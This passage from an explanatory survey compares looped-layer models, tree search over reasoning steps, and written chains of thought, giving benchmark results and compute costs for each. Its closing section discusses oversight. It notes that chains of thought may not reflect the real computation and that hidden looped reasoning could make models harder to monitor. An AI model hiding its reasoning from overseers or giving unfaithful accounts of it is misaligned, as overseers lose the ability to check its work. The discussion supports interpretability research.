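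One reason may be that the output layer has learned to read only the hidden states that occur within the training depth. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) finds that extra loops help only while the hidden states still match what the output layer can read, and that normalising the state after each loop stops it from settling. Labovich found the opposite about normalisation in puzzle networks. The causal experiments in both papers used small networks on synthetic tasks or puzzles, so the result may depend on details of the design. Yang and colleagues' connectivity network fails for a different reason, a bias in the loop itself, and nobody has shown that language models share this bias.

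Looping can still help with longer problems if training includes the loops. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) tested models that choose an answer instead of writing text. On chains of reasoning longer than any in training, its looped encoder models scored 17 to 23 points higher than models that ran once. Returns diminish as the number of loops grows, however. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) repeated four layers up to 12 times and found that accuracy follows

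$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where D is the total number of layers run. By this formula, going from 24 to 48 layers adds no more than going from 4 to 8. In *LoopMTP* (2026), the model's predictions on question answering, mathematics and code improved up to seven training loops and became slightly worse with nine.

The amount of looping a model uses does not match how difficult people find a problem. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the model's choice after the first iteration was already its final one for 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. The models' choices changed about as often on easy mathematics problems as on hard ones. When Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop once its predictions barely changed, it ran 3.5 more iterations on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

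### UpLoop: adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *UpLoop* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added loops to an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, during fine-tuning. It repeats each middle layer before passing the result to the next layer, because looping the whole stack would feed the output of late layers into early layers that have never received such input.

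The first run of a layer is unchanged. In later runs, learned gates shrink the layer's update by multiplying each part of it by a number between 0 and 1. After training, the second and third runs changed the hidden state 14% to 21% as much as the first. The training objective also penalises a loop that fails to improve on the one before it.

The table gives average scores on 20 tests. The fourth loop of the model trained with three reuses the gates of the third.

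| Loops in training | Loops in the test | Mathematics (5 tests) | Code (6 tests) | Other (9 tests) | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53.8 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 51.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 55.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 60.8 | 49.5 | 62.3 | 58.07 |
| 3 | 4 | 59.5 | 51.7 | 62.6 | 58.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 61.4 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 58.70 |

On average, adding a fourth loop without training for it achieved most of the small gain from training with four. All six code scores rose, but all five mathematics scores fell. Running four loops takes about 31% more layer computation than running three, so someone using the model for mathematics would use more computation and get slightly worse answers. Chen and colleagues do not explain why code and mathematics differed. Their result also covers only one extra loop, while Ouro's worst losses came after three or four.

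TRM, which overthought on hard sudokus, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) are much smaller looped networks that solve puzzles instead of writing text. Both use deep supervision, which corrects the network's answer at several points in the loop. According to Labovich, they outperform other models that use the same amount of computation. But their original tests used the same kinds of problems and depth as training, so it is unclear how much of their advantage comes from reusing the same weights and how much from an ability to solve harder problems with more iterations.

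### Searching over lines of reasoning

A tree search can treat a written solution as a sequence of moves. The root is the question, each action adds a line of text, and each node is a partial solution. The transitions are exact because each new state is the old text plus the added line, whereas a language model that searches in chess has to predict the new position. The rules of chess determine who has won, but no similar rules determine whether a line of reasoning is correct, so a learned scorer has to estimate that.

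Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, built such a search around Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. They then sampled solutions to each training problem, kept 51 of them, and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They trained the scorer, a second network, to predict this label from a partial solution. At each new node, the language model proposes several next lines and the scorer rates them.

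One study compared AlphaZero's selection rule with ReSCALE, which uses the Gumbel method of Danihelka and colleagues, on GSM8K and Game24. In Game24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24.

| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero's rule | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
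| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With AlphaZero's rule, accuracy levels off and then declines as the search budget grows. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that led to wrong answers and found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few lines. A larger budget made this worse because the program favours the most visited line when it chooses. MuZero can fail in the same way when its model overestimates an action's value.

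ReSCALE spreads its visits more evenly at the root because it divides each round's simulations equally among the remaining candidates before dropping the worse half. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE solved 60.1% of problems. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without the elimination rounds and by 1.7 points without the Gumbel noise, so most of the benefit comes from the elimination rounds.

ReSCALE improves only modestly with budget. From the middle to the largest budget on GSM8K, it gained 0.5 points, less than the 0.9-point spread between search settings. The researchers also increased the tree's width, its depth and the number of simulations together, so the table does not show which of these hurt AlphaZero's rule. Llama 2 is also a weak model by current standards. Ouro's smaller base model solves 79% of GSM8K problems without search.

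Neither selection rule corrects errors in the scorer. Suppose one solution in 100 is wrong but scores higher than every correct one. A program that samples 32 solutions and keeps the one with the highest score will choose one of these wrong solutions 28% of the time. With 500 samples, it will do so more than 99% of the time. The Gumbel guarantee does not prevent this because it assumes correct values.

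The search also depends on what the language model proposes. If the model has a 5% chance of writing the one line needed to continue, 24 samples will all miss it 29% of the time. A chess program doesn't have this problem because it can list every legal move.

### Written chains of thought

Deployed reasoning models mostly use neither of these methods. Developers train them to write long chains of thought, and the models use more computation by writing more tokens. Such a chain falls between a loop and a search. The model can drop one approach and try another, but it has no separate scorer and no program that keeps track of untried branches, so it has to decide for itself when to go back.

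Writing each step as a token limits how much information the model can pass to the next step. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a written token carries at most 16 bits, while the model's hidden state holds 5,280 numbers for each token. A loop can therefore keep much more information between steps, perhaps including several unfinished ideas. But writing a token also removes small errors. If the hidden state has drifted slightly but still produces the right token, the next step starts from that token without the drift, whereas a loop carries the drift into the next iteration.

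A chain can also fail because a false statement stays in the text and influences every later token unless the model detects it. Labovich adds that training limits the useful length of a chain, much as it limits the number of loops. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* notes that accuracy on reasoning tests has continued to rise with longer chains, and proves that a looped model can simulate the steps of a chain.

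A model can also combine loops with written reasoning. The larger reasoning version of Ouro writes a chain of thought and loops its layers for every token. Its chain of thought was of little use without enough loops: on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 3% with one loop, 70% with three and 65% with four, the number used in training.

### Comparing the costs

In Huginn's speed test, each extra iteration added about 0.15 milliseconds per token, so going from 4 to 32 iterations made the model 6.6 times slower. Every token takes this extra time, including easy ones, unless the model stops early. A chain of thought adds computation only where the model writes more, but it needs memory for every token written. Huginn can reuse memory across its iterations with no clear loss of accuracy. It also learned to use its iterations from ordinary text, whereas chains of thought usually require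 special training examples.

Tree search used the most computation in these experiments. In Ugadiarov and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 used about 3,500 tokens to write 32 separate solutions to a GSM8K problem, or about 110 per solution. At that rate, the largest search budget is equivalent to about 150 solutions, not counting the scorer's work. Sampling 32 solutions and keeping the highest-scoring one solved 53.4% of problems. ReSCALE's smallest searches solved slightly more with fewer tokens.

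No one has yet compared looping with chains of thought at equal computation in a well-controlled test. Geiping and colleagues leave this to future work. Existing models don't allow a controlled comparison because Huginn and OLMo differ in their training data, and Ouro's reasoning versions use both methods at once.

### What an observer can read

A search tree is the easiest of the three to inspect. It records the lines the program considered, how often it visited each one and how the scorer rated them, but the reasons for those ratings remain hidden inside the scorer. A chain of thought is also readable, but Olszowiec and colleagues note that it does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer.

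Looped reasoning leaves no text, but researchers can feed the state after each iteration to the model's output layer to see which token it would produce. This reveals less than a written argument. Olszowiec and colleagues cite an earlier study that decoded Huginn's states this way and found no clear hidden chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's intermediate steps agree with its final answers more closely than written chains do. This agreement may reveal little about how the model reached the answer, since Ouro usually settles on its final token in the first loop.

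Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that hidden reasoning may make models harder to oversee. They argue that ordinary models already compute a great deal between their layers, that the written reasoning of leading models is becoming harder to interpret, and that researchers therefore need tools for reading hidden states in any case. Researchers have used such tools to recover the DRC's planned routes in Sokoban, where a plan corresponds to squares on the board. It is much less clear what a plan would look like in a language model's hidden state.
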